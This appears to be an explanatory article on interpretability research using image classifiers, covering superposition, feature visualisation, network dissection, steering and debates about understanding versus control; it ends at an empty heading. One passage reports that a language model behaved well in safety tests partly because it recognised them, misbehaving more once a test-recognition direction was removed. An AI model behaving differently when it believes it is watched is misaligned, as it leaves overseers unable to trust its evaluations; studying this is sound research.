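# Image models as a testing ground for interpretability: understanding and controlling what neural networks represent

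## Why image models are used to develop interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers study which properties of an input affect a neural network, how the network stores them, and how they lead to an output. Much of the early work used networks that process images, and several methods now common in the study of language models started there. The work has two aims, understanding and control. Understanding a representation means being able to explain it well enough to correctly predict how it responds to new inputs and to outside interference. Controlling a model means being able to change its behaviour in an intended way without changing the rest of it. People often mistake success at one for success at the other. The difference is easier to see in image models, because an experimenter can look at what a network supposedly represents and alter the picture to check.

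### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier turns a grid of pixels into a list of scores, one for each possible class. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel (red, green, blue), so a 224-by-224-pixel image enters the network as 150,528 numbers.

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is the convolutional network that appears most often in this literature. A Google-led team entered it in an image-recognition contest in 2014. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists the size of every layer, so readers can follow an image through the network. The first layer slides 64 filters across the image. Each filter covers a window of 7×7 pixels and has one weight for each of the 147 numbers in that window. At each position, the filter multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. It moves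 two pixels at a time, so its outputs form a 112×112 grid, called a channel. Each of the 64 filters produces one channel.

Later layers repeat the operation on the channels below them. Pooling steps between them keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the grid's height and width. By the last convolutional layer, the grid has shrunk to 7×7 and the number of channels has grown to 1,024. The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions and computes 1,000 weighted sums of the 1,024 averages. These sums are the class scores, which the softmax function converts to probabilities.

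ResNet-50 is the other convolutional network to know. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) observed that adding layers to an ordinary network eventually raised its error, even on its training images. They added a shortcut around every few layers, so that a block with input $x$ outputs $F(x) + x$ and its weights only have to learn a correction $F(x)$ to $x$. ResNet-50 has fifty layers and ends with 2,048 channels on a 7×7 grid.

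*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and treats them the way a language model treats words. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224×224-pixel image gives 14×14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the "Base" size), and the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. The model also puts an extra vector at the front of the sequence, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image.

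All 197 vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with two steps. First, the attention step gives every vector a weighted mixture of information from all the others. Then a small network (the MLP) processes each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector that came in, much like ResNet's shortcuts, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model computes the class scores only from the final state of the class token, which by then has collected information from the patches.

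A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position and covers only a small window, so locality is built into the design. In a vision transformer, attention links every patch to every other from the first layer, and the model has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

A supervised ViT learns from images with class labels. CLIP learns from pairs of images and texts. Its training pushes the vector for a picture towards the vector for its caption and away from the vectors for other captions. DINOv2 learns from images alone. CLIP and DINOv2 don't produce scores for a fixed list of classes on their own, so experimenters who want such scores usually freeze the model and train one linear layer on top. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) did this for every model it compared.

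### The vocabulary, with examples

A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional network, one channel. Researchers count a channel as a single detector because all its numbers (12,544 in a first-layer channel of InceptionV1) come from the same filter. An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that part of the network produces for a given input. Some units in an early layer of InceptionV1 have a high activation when a curve of the right orientation crosses their window and a low one for a straight line.

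The activations of a layer with $n$ units can be plotted as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space, and a direction is any vector in it, which represents a weighted combination of units. In one example from *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, an image built to activate a "mosaic" unit and a "black and white" unit together comes out as a black-and-white mosaic.

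A feature is a property of the input that researchers claim the network represents, such as a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. The definition includes the word "claim" because researchers haven't settled what should count as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used one they admitted was slightly circular, that a feature is a property a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They were more definite about how networks represent features, describing a layer's activation vector as approximately a sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present.

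Many units in image models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes the models harder to interpret than if each feature had its own unit. The standard example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether a subtle shared property explained this and concluded that it did not, because the images that excite the unit contain eyes and whiskers, or furry legs, or shiny bonnets.

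The leading hypothesis about why this happens is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues found what looks like a case of it in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and car windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can usually still distinguish them.

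A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others look faintly active, but this interference matters less when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. This proves that superposition can occur, but the researchers left open how far the result carries over to full-sized networks.

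A spurious correlation is a link in the training set between a class and something irrelevant to it. If most photographs of ducks and gulls have water behind them, a classifier can identify waterbirds accurately in those photographs by responding to the water. It will then fail on a duck in a field.

Four datasets come up repeatedly:

- ImageNet, in the version nearly everyone uses, has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images.
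- CUB consists of photographs of 200 bird species with labels for visible attributes such as bill shape and wing colour.
- Waterbirds pastes birds from CUB onto backgrounds of land or water, so that type of bird and background mostly match in training and can be mismatched in testing.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, each with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, among them blond hair and eyeglasses.

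### What images offer an experimenter

The most obvious reason to use image models is that their features can be shown as pictures. A researcher can collect the photographs that activate a unit most, or start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Snouts, fur and grass often appear in the same photographs, so the photographs alone don't show which of them the unit responds to. Everything in a synthetic image, however, is there because it raised the activation. A language researcher can list the passages that activate a neuron, but has no comparably direct way to synthesise such a passage, because words can't be changed in small steps as pixels can.

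People can also judge such pictures quickly and without training, so studies can collect large samples. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 participants online and paid them $2.95 each for sessions of 10 to 13 minutes. For roughly $1,300 in payments, they collected about 13,400 usable responses on features from six models. Specialist judgement scales less well, but *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) still uses some 6,600 features that its research team annotated by hand.

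With labeled images, researchers can answer some questions without further human judgment. In some datasets, annotators have outlined every object, part and material pixel by pixel. Researchers can lay the activation grid of each unit in a network over these outlines and compute how well it matches "wheel" or "grass". Attribute labels like those in CUB and CelebA let researchers check whether a supposed "yellow wing" feature is active on exactly the birds with yellow wings.

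Images can be changed one property at a time, which allows something close to a controlled experiment. To test whether certain InceptionV1 units detect curves, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves and varied orientation, curvature and background separately. They also rotated photographs that excited one curve unit. That unit's activation faded and the unit for the neighbouring orientation became active, as expected if these units detect curves. For a unit that seemed to detect dog heads, they suggested rendering a 3D model of a head from different angles. Sentences are harder to vary this way because swapping one word tends to change grammar, tone and meaning together. The Waterbirds dataset applies the same idea to a whole set of images, including ducks on land, so researchers can use it to test interventions meant to remove a classifier's reliance on background.

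Some image models are also small enough to study in full. Distill's introduction to a series of articles on InceptionV1 put the network at around 10,000 unique neurons and proposed that a group could go through them all. Studying every neuron guards against the most common suspicion about this research, that authors show only the few units that made sense. Image transformers have grown larger, but the Base model that most studies use has 86 million parameters. Dosovitskiy and colleagues were already citing language models with more than 100 billion at the time.

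Finally, neuroscientists have studied animal vision for decades, and interpretability researchers have borrowed both methods and hypotheses from them. One standard method in visual neuroscience is to vary a stimulus and plot a cell's response, which produces a tuning curve. Researchers also looked for edge and curve detectors in networks because biologists believed that brains contain them. A match with biology gives some independent reason to think a feature is real, though it cannot show that a particular network uses the feature in the way researchers suppose.

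### Where images mislead

Many visual features have no name. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by a family of units that respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth, blurry texture on the other. The units turned out to be simple and probably useful, since an object in focus against a soft background produces this pattern at its edge. The name "high-low frequency detector" had to be invented for them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes similar features in the middle layers of transformers, such as features for the narrow gap between two objects or for vanishing points. A method that matches units against a fixed list of labelled concepts will miss these features, and the units will look uninterpretable because the list is incomplete.

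Images also lack natural tokens. Text is made of pieces from a known vocabulary, and a language model's internal state can be partly decoded by checking which next word it favours. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prisma* that image patches come from no such vocabulary, that the class token has different statistical properties from the patches around it, and that many vision models do not predict anything as easy to interpret as a word. The patch grid is also arbitrary, and it affects what the network learns. One first-layer feature in a supervised ViT responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid. If the picture is shifted so that the same corner straddles several patches, the feature stays inactive, so the natural label "corner detector" is inaccurate.

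The most serious problem is that an image can be convincing but misleading. *Feature Visualization* includes an InceptionV1 unit whose synthetic image shows the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several different images that excite the unit, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with roughly the right colour and texture, which strongly excited the unit. The first image alone would have suggested that the unit detects dogs' heads, which does not explain its response to the spoon.

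Optimising a synthetic image to excite a unit without any constraints produces high-frequency noise that people can't interpret, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. Stronger constraints make the image look more natural, but they also make it harder to tell how much of it came from the network and how much from the constraints.

People's confidence in their interpretation of a feature is only weakly related to whether they are right. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. Of the six models, DINOv2 had the highest average confidence, 3.68, yet its features came last when participants had to predict where in a new image a feature would be active. The confidence ranking deserves little weight, though, because the six averages range only from 3.38 to 3.68.

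Image models may also be an unusually easy testing ground. Elhage and colleagues observed that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1 correspond to clean features, whereas such neurons seem rare in large language models. A tool that depends on clean units may fail on other models, including newer image models, since vision transformers tend to be more polysemantic than convolutional networks. Architecture is part of the reason. When a layer applies its non-linear function to each unit separately, the axes of activation space are special, and features are somewhat more likely to line up with them. A transformer's residual stream has no special axes, so there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

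### From convolutional units to sparse dictionaries

Between 2013 and 2021 most of this research looked at units in convolutional networks. It was unclear from the start whether units were the right thing to study. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single units, but a few years later David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that units were interpretable more often than random directions. Researchers working with visualisation and labelled images still mostly studied one unit at a time, as did those in the circuits programme of 2020 and 2021, who tried to work out algorithms from the weights connecting InceptionV1's units. Attention then shifted to language models, where single neurons proved much less helpful and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a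 large learned dictionary. Gorton (2024) then applied these to the early layers of InceptionV1, finding curve detectors that filled gaps in the family already known from single units and splitting some polysemantic units into cleaner parts. Work on vision transformers started more slowly, which Joseph and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of shared software and pretrained dictionaries. Their 2025 toolkit supplied more than 80 sets of dictionary weights and covered over 75 image and video models. By 2026 Colin and colleagues were comparing six vision transformers using only dictionary directions, not individual neurons, in their main study.

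## What counts as understanding a representation and what counts as controlling it

Researchers label units and dictionary directions with short phrases such as "curve detector" or "blue feathers". The same phrase can stand for a weak claim or a very strong one, and researchers often don't specify which they mean. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, since the researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

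### Four claims about a feature

The weakest claim is that a description fits the inputs that activate the feature. For example, a researcher collects the photographs that activate the feature most strongly, sees fur in all of them and labels the feature "fur". Because the label came from those photographs, its fit to them is weak evidence that the label is correct.

It is harder to predict how the feature responds to inputs that played no part in writing the description. Held-out photographs allow a test, and altered images allow a better one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, propose a measure for experiments in which people make the predictions:

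$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The subtraction matters because people can guess many of the answers without help. If participants are right 70% of the time with an explanation and 65% without it, the explanation has added only five percentage points.

Both claims concern what makes the feature active. To cover how the feature affects later parts of the network, the description must also predict what happens when someone changes the feature itself while leaving the image alone. The usual experiments are ablation, which removes a feature's contribution (for example by setting its activation to zero), and steering, which raises or lowers the activation while the network runs.

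Confirming a description of a component takes more than showing that the component affects the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. If ablating a component changes the output, the component is causally relevant. To establish its role, researchers have to state what operation it performs and derive from this which later quantities should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same. For example, if "blue feathers" correctly describes a feature, suppressing that feature should lower the score for blue jays and leave the score for brown sparrows roughly unchanged.

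The most demanding claim is to explain how the network computes the feature in enough detail that someone could rebuild it. Circuits researchers tried to rebuild curve detectors this way by setting their weights by hand. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, proposes a related test in which researchers would replace a model's real activations with ones calculated from the explanation and check whether the model still performs as well. Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

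Understanding a feature requires only predicting how it responds to new inputs and what changing it does. Rebuilding the feature also requires knowing where it comes from.

### Four tests of control

Suppose an engineer suppresses a "water" feature so that a bird classifier stops relying on water in the background. This counts as control only if it has the intended effect, so the classifier should now recognise more of the ducks that stand on land.

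Other behaviour also has to survive. The same classifier might need its water feature to tell a lake from a meadow. Barez and colleagues define a specificity score for this:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

Here $s(S,B)$ is the average effect on behaviour $B$ of intervening on the components $S$, and the sum runs over the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If the target shifts by 0.3 and two controls shift by 0.1 each, specificity is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The formula averages effects before taking the absolute value, so if an intervention raises a control score on half the images and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the formula registers no effect on that control.

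Third, the effect has to hold on new inputs, including kinds of image the engineer didn't use when choosing the intervention. Averages can also mislead here, because a large effect on a few images can hide that the rest show none. Barez and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of inputs on which the effect exceeds a chosen threshold. For classifiers with a spurious correlation, researchers often use worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst (ducks on land, for example).

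The method should also outperform a simple alternative. Activation spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a large enough shift in an arbitrary direction may well change the output. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any new method with random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), single neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes. A probe is a simple model, often a weighted sum, trained to predict a property from the activations.

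An engineer could pass all four tests without knowing why the intervention works.

### Explanation as knowing what would change

The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives an influential account of how explaining relates to manipulating. On his account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least under some background conditions. Explaining Y means showing how Y would have differed if its causes had differed. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one, so the reading doesn't explain the storm.

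Woodward set strict conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y. The intervention must fix the value of X, overriding X's usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, or be correlated with some other cause of Y. Lowering the barometer's needle by reducing the air pressure over the whole region would not be an intervention on the barometer alone, because the pressure affects the weather directly.

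He also held that an explanatory relation must stay the same under some range of interventions, but need not do so under all of them. A spring's extension is proportional to the weight on it until the spring overstretches. Similarly, the blue-jay score might follow the "blue feathers" activation for moderate changes but change erratically when a researcher raises the activation to ten times its normal maximum. An account of the feature should include the range over which this relation holds.

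In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about image models. They treat an interpretation as a hypothesis that remains unconfirmed until someone changes the feature and sees the predicted result. They compare this to genetics, where they claim biologists did not truly understand how genes control traits until they could manipulate DNA. A proper method, in their view, needs features that people can recognise and a precise way to change them, and it must work on existing models. They argue that earlier tools offered "interpretation without control or control without interpretation", and that sparse autoencoders can offer both. They illustrate this with experiments on bird photographs and on street and landscape scenes.

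This demand goes further than Woodward's account, in which he asks what would happen under an intervention but doesn't insist that anyone carry it out. Astronomers, for example, explain eclipses without moving the Moon. Stevens and colleagues themselves mention Mendel, who worked out rules of inheritance by crossing pea plants long before anyone could edit a gene. But the demand is reasonable for neural networks. Changing one activation and running the rest of the network takes a fraction of a second, although it is harder to say what the result proves.

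### Readable, used and steerable

Suppose a layer has two units, one whose activation $a$ responds to water and one whose activation $b$ responds to webbed feet. The classifier's "waterbird" score is $2a + 0b$, and $a = b$ in every photograph the researcher has.

A probe reads $b$ perfectly. For a photograph in which both activations are 3, ablating $b$ changes nothing, but adding the vector $(1,1)$ to the activations raises the score by 2.

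| Change | Activations $(a, b)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Set $b$ to zero | (3, 0) | 6 |
| Set $a$ to zero | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Add (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 8 |
| Add (0, 1) | (3, 4) | 6 |
| Add (1, 0) | (4, 3) | 8 |

So $b$ is readable, and moving along a direction that includes $b$ changes the score, but the classifier doesn't use $b$. A researcher who ran only the probe and the $(1,1)$ experiment could easily conclude that the classifier recognises waterbirds by their feet. That would be wrong, because the classifier would give a score of zero to a duck in a field, with $a = 0$ and $b = 3$.

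The probe's success is even less informative than it looks, because $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data. A probe could predict $b$ from the water unit alone, so it would be just as accurate if the layer had no unit for feet.

The steering result has a similar weakness. When $b = a$, every score of the form $c\,a + (2-c)\,b$ equals $2a$, whatever the number $c$, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish between these scores. Adding $(1,1)$ raises each of them by $c + (2-c) = 2$, so the experiment would have given the same result if the classifier had used only the feet. Changing one unit alone does distinguish between them, because setting $b$ to zero lowers the score by $(2-c)\,b$, which depends on $c$. In Woodward's terms, adding $(1,1)$ is not an intervention on $b$, since it also changes the score through $a$.

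Summary scores can also mislead. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a set of components as the fraction of performance lost when researchers ablate the set, and its sufficiency as the fraction that remains when they ablate everything else. If the score itself is the measure of performance, $a$ gets 1 on both and $b$ gets 0. The pair $\{a, b\}$ also gets 1 on both, although $b$ contributes nothing. Researchers therefore need to check whether a smaller set would do as well.

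An ablation that has no effect doesn't always mean that a unit is idle, either. If the formula were instead $2\max(a, b)$, twice the larger activation, ablating either unit alone would leave the score at 6, but ablating both would reduce it to 0, because each unit backs up the other. Something like this happens in language models, where later components partly compensate for an attention head that researchers have removed, an effect called self-repair. Researchers don't have the formula for a real network, so after a null result they should ablate suspected backups together.

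Information can also be readable in the brain without being used. Hu and colleagues describe research on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some parts of it predicted how people categorised the object.

### What a steering experiment leaves open

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues develop this problem into a general critique in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Their examples come mostly from language models, but the reasoning applies to any network. They use a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association (do A and B occur together?), the middle is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from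 one rung cannot by itself support a claim on a higher one.

Reading $b$ off the activations is evidence of association. Steering goes further, and Joshi and colleagues accept that it shows something causal. If adding a direction $v$ reliably changes the output, researchers have found a way to influence the model's behaviour. Saying that the model represents the concept is a stronger claim, because it means that $v$ corresponds to an internal variable that the model uses in its own computation. Successful steering doesn't establish this, since $v$ might combine several concepts, other directions might work equally well, or adding $v$ might exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take.

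To narrow the gap, Joshi and colleagues suggest showing that the direction works on data from other sources and affects only a limited part of the model's behaviour. Ideally, researchers would also have a higher-level description of the computation and show that it correctly predicts the effects of combined interventions.

Stevens and colleagues hold that manipulation is necessary for understanding, which is compatible with the critique that it is not sufficient. The two sides still disagree about how much a successful manipulation proves, because Stevens and colleagues count theirs as strong evidence that they have interpreted the features correctly. A manipulation is better evidence when it confirms a specific prediction. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature, the classifier's answer changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a related bird without blue plumage, which is much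 stronger evidence than a change to a random class. But Clark's nutcracker also lacks the blue jay's crest, so a direction that represented blue feathers and a crest together could have produced the same result. Distinguishing the two interpretations would require a crested bird of another colour or a blue bird without a crest.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how they read verbs such as "encodes", which they place high on the ladder but some researchers may use loosely, so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

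They say that counterfactual claims, about what a model would have done on the same input under a different intervention, are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong in one respect, since a researcher can run the same photograph through a fixed classifier twice, once with an activation set to zero, and compare the answers. The difficulty is real when the question is about a concept, because asking what the classifier would have answered "without its representation of water" assumes that the researcher already knows which activations make up that representation.

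### Should usefulness decide?

If understanding is this hard to establish, researchers might do better to ask whether a method helps with a task. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which explains why their team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. They now choose a long-term goal, find a measurable proxy task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

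Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model misbehaved in 0% of safety tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood the model very incompletely, and the direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did no better.

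A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders could reproduce activations with few features, but found afterwards that it couldn't say what a better score meant. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy and fail elsewhere. In the toy classifier, the direction $(1,1)$ and the theory that the classifier looks at feet both seem very useful when judged only on photographs where $a$ and $b$ are equal. Google DeepMind's post anticipates part of this objection by urging researchers to attack their own proxies and test on different data. Both camps would therefore want photographs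 of ducks in fields, but they disagree about whether researchers need a theory to decide which photographs to look for.

Gao's case for full understanding rests on that need. Someone who fixes broken software by switching settings until it works can't tell when it will break again. Knowing why the fix works often makes it possible to foresee which changes will undo it. Gao also compares mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, while outside tests give a few bits of information each. One reader replied to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a partial explanation might miss hidden structure that invalidates the explanation. This objection is weaker for a small image classifier than for a frontier language model.

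These are still arguments from usefulness, but over a longer period. A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the same kind of argument when it says that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Vision research has some examples of delayed benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits a method for visualising features with helping Zeiler and Fergus find a record-setting ImageNet classifier in 2013. It also cites register tokens, extra vectors that improved vision transformers after researchers noticed that the models were using background patches as storage space.

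Hu and colleagues come closer to valuing understanding for its own sake. They treat trained networks as objects of scientific study and count discovering how one works as a scientific result, whether or not it has an application. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by what people can do with them, but make an exception for studies of model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. The Google DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should do such work but thinks researchers already favour it more than its results justify. The team's post accepts a falsifiable prediction drawn from an interpretation as a proxy task, which is also what researchers who value understanding for its own sake ask for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a short forum post, raises the worry that this option won't last in practice, because when a field measures both understanding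 and successful interventions, the second measure displaces the first.

### Control without understanding, and the reverse

Adversarial perturbations are the standard vision example of control without understanding. These are changes to an image, often too small for people to notice, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker can calculate how each pixel value affects the score for a chosen class and move every value slightly in the direction that raises that score, without knowing what any unit in the network represents.

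Adversarial attacks can do impressively well on the tests of control. The attacker can choose in advance which wrong answer the classifier gives, and the picture looks the same to a person. Some perturbations also work on new inputs. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a single pattern could fool a classifier on most of the images they added it to. Random noise of the same size has far less effect. But the attacker changes only the input, so this is control over individual answers and leaves the classifier itself unchanged.

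Stevens and colleagues describe such perturbations as uninterpretable, which is broadly fair but omits a partial explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014. In a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$, moving every input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With 150,528 inputs, many tiny changes can add up to a large one. This helps explain why small perturbations can work, but not which features carry a particular perturbation through the network or why it produces "ostrich" rather than "bus".

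The best candidates for understanding without control are units that respond selectively to one kind of image but matter little to the classifier's answers. Hu and colleagues cite studies by Morcos and colleagues (2018) and by Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. They also cite work by David Bau and colleagues that found interpretable units whose manipulation did change a network's behaviour, so some selective units do affect it. When a selective unit has no such effect, a researcher can describe it correctly, predict its response to new photographs, and even predict that ablating it will do nothing, yet still be unable to use it to change what the classifier does.

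## Describing units by the images that activate them

Researchers usually study what a unit represents by looking at the images that activate it. They can compare the active parts of those images with regions that people have labelled, synthesise an image that activates the unit as much as possible, or have software name what the photographs that activate it most have in common. All of these methods record how a unit responds to different inputs and leave the network unchanged.

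### Matching units to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison with labelled regions. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. The method takes one unit at a time and collects its activation at every position of every image. It then sets a threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed. Since an activation grid is much coarser than the image, the method enlarges the grid to the image's size and marks every pixel above the threshold as active. Finally, it compares the active pixels $M$ with the pixels $L_c$ that carry the label for a concept $c$, using a score called intersection over union:

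$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum |M \cap L_c|}{\sum |M \cup L_c|}$$

The sums cover the images in the dataset that have labels of the relevant kind. Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels, 300 pixels carry the label "wheel", and 100 pixels are in both groups. The union contains 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the score is 100/400 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues label each unit with its highest-scoring concept and count the unit as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

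This is a low bar. In the example, 20 shared pixels would be enough (20/480 ≈ 0.042), even though 90% of the active area would then lie outside any wheel. But high scores are hard to reach, because the activation threshold leaves the unit active on only about 0.5% of pixels. If a concept covers 5% of pixels, a unit active only inside the concept still scores only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that with other cut-offs the number of detectors changes but the ranking of networks stays stable. Their method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to proving that a particular unit detects wheels.

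Raters checked the labels on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, which had been trained to classify scenes. For each unit, they saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. Among units that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to.

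A second experiment showed that units are interpretable more often than random directions. The researchers applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 activations $f(x)$ of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the old ones. If $g$ is the rest of the network, computing $g(Q^{T}r)$ from the rotated activations $r = Qf(x)$ gives exactly the same output as the original network, because $Q^{T}$ undoes the rotation. But the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts than the original layer.

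### Synthesising an image for a unit

Feature visualization needs no labelled data. For channel $k$, it searches for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big[ \sum_{i,j} a_k(x)_{ij} - \lambda R(x) \Big]$$

where $a_k(x)_{ij}$ is the channel's activation at position $(i,j)$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the software calculates how every pixel affects the expression in brackets and changes all of them slightly in the direction that raises it. To visualise a class, *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising the class score before the softmax, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes.

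The high-frequency noise from an unconstrained search comes partly from pooling and from filters that move more than one pixel at a time, which put checkerboard patterns into the calculated changes to the image. A common choice of $R$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. This suppresses noise, but it also suppresses sharp edges, which may be what the unit responds to. Other regularisers shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it still excites the unit after these changes. Others allow only images that a separate generative model can produce, so a realistic ear or eye may come from that model rather than from what the unit detects.

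Researchers get varied images, like those that revealed the fur detector, by generating several together and penalising them for resembling each other. For one unit in a late layer of InceptionV1, this produced images of several kinds of ball. The penalty can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

### Naming units automatically

Someone still has to describe these pictures in words, which is slow for a network with thousands of units. MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) trains a captioning model on human-written descriptions of groups of highly activating images, then uses it to describe new units. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP to measure how well each phrase in a long list matches a unit's most activating images, so it doesn't need human-written descriptions. According to *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026), a fixed list can lack the right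 phrase, while MILAN's free-form captions tend to be too specific.

Their own method names a unit by repeatedly proposing concepts and testing them. It begins with the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, measures how strongly 50 photographs of each class activate the unit, and puts the five best names and five random ones on a scoreboard. A language model is given the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. An image generator then makes five pictures of that concept, and their average activation becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the top three names, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label. For one unit, the best class names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", but pictures of weightlifting, tested in later rounds, activated it more strongly. On average, 25% of the final labels came from the language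 model and the rest from the list of classes.

Because the procedure keeps only the highest-scoring label, it can miss some of what a polysemantic unit responds to. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the language model may spend all ten rounds refining "cat". Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving such units several labels from the scoreboard.

They also tested some labels by editing photographs with an image-editing model. When they removed a volcano from one scene and a steam train from another, the activations of the units with those labels fell almost to zero. This is better evidence than another photograph of a volcano, because the rest of the scene stayed much the same. But the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or left artefacts behind, and in those cases a surprising activation could result from either a wrong label or a bad edit.

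### Making a network show the wrong picture

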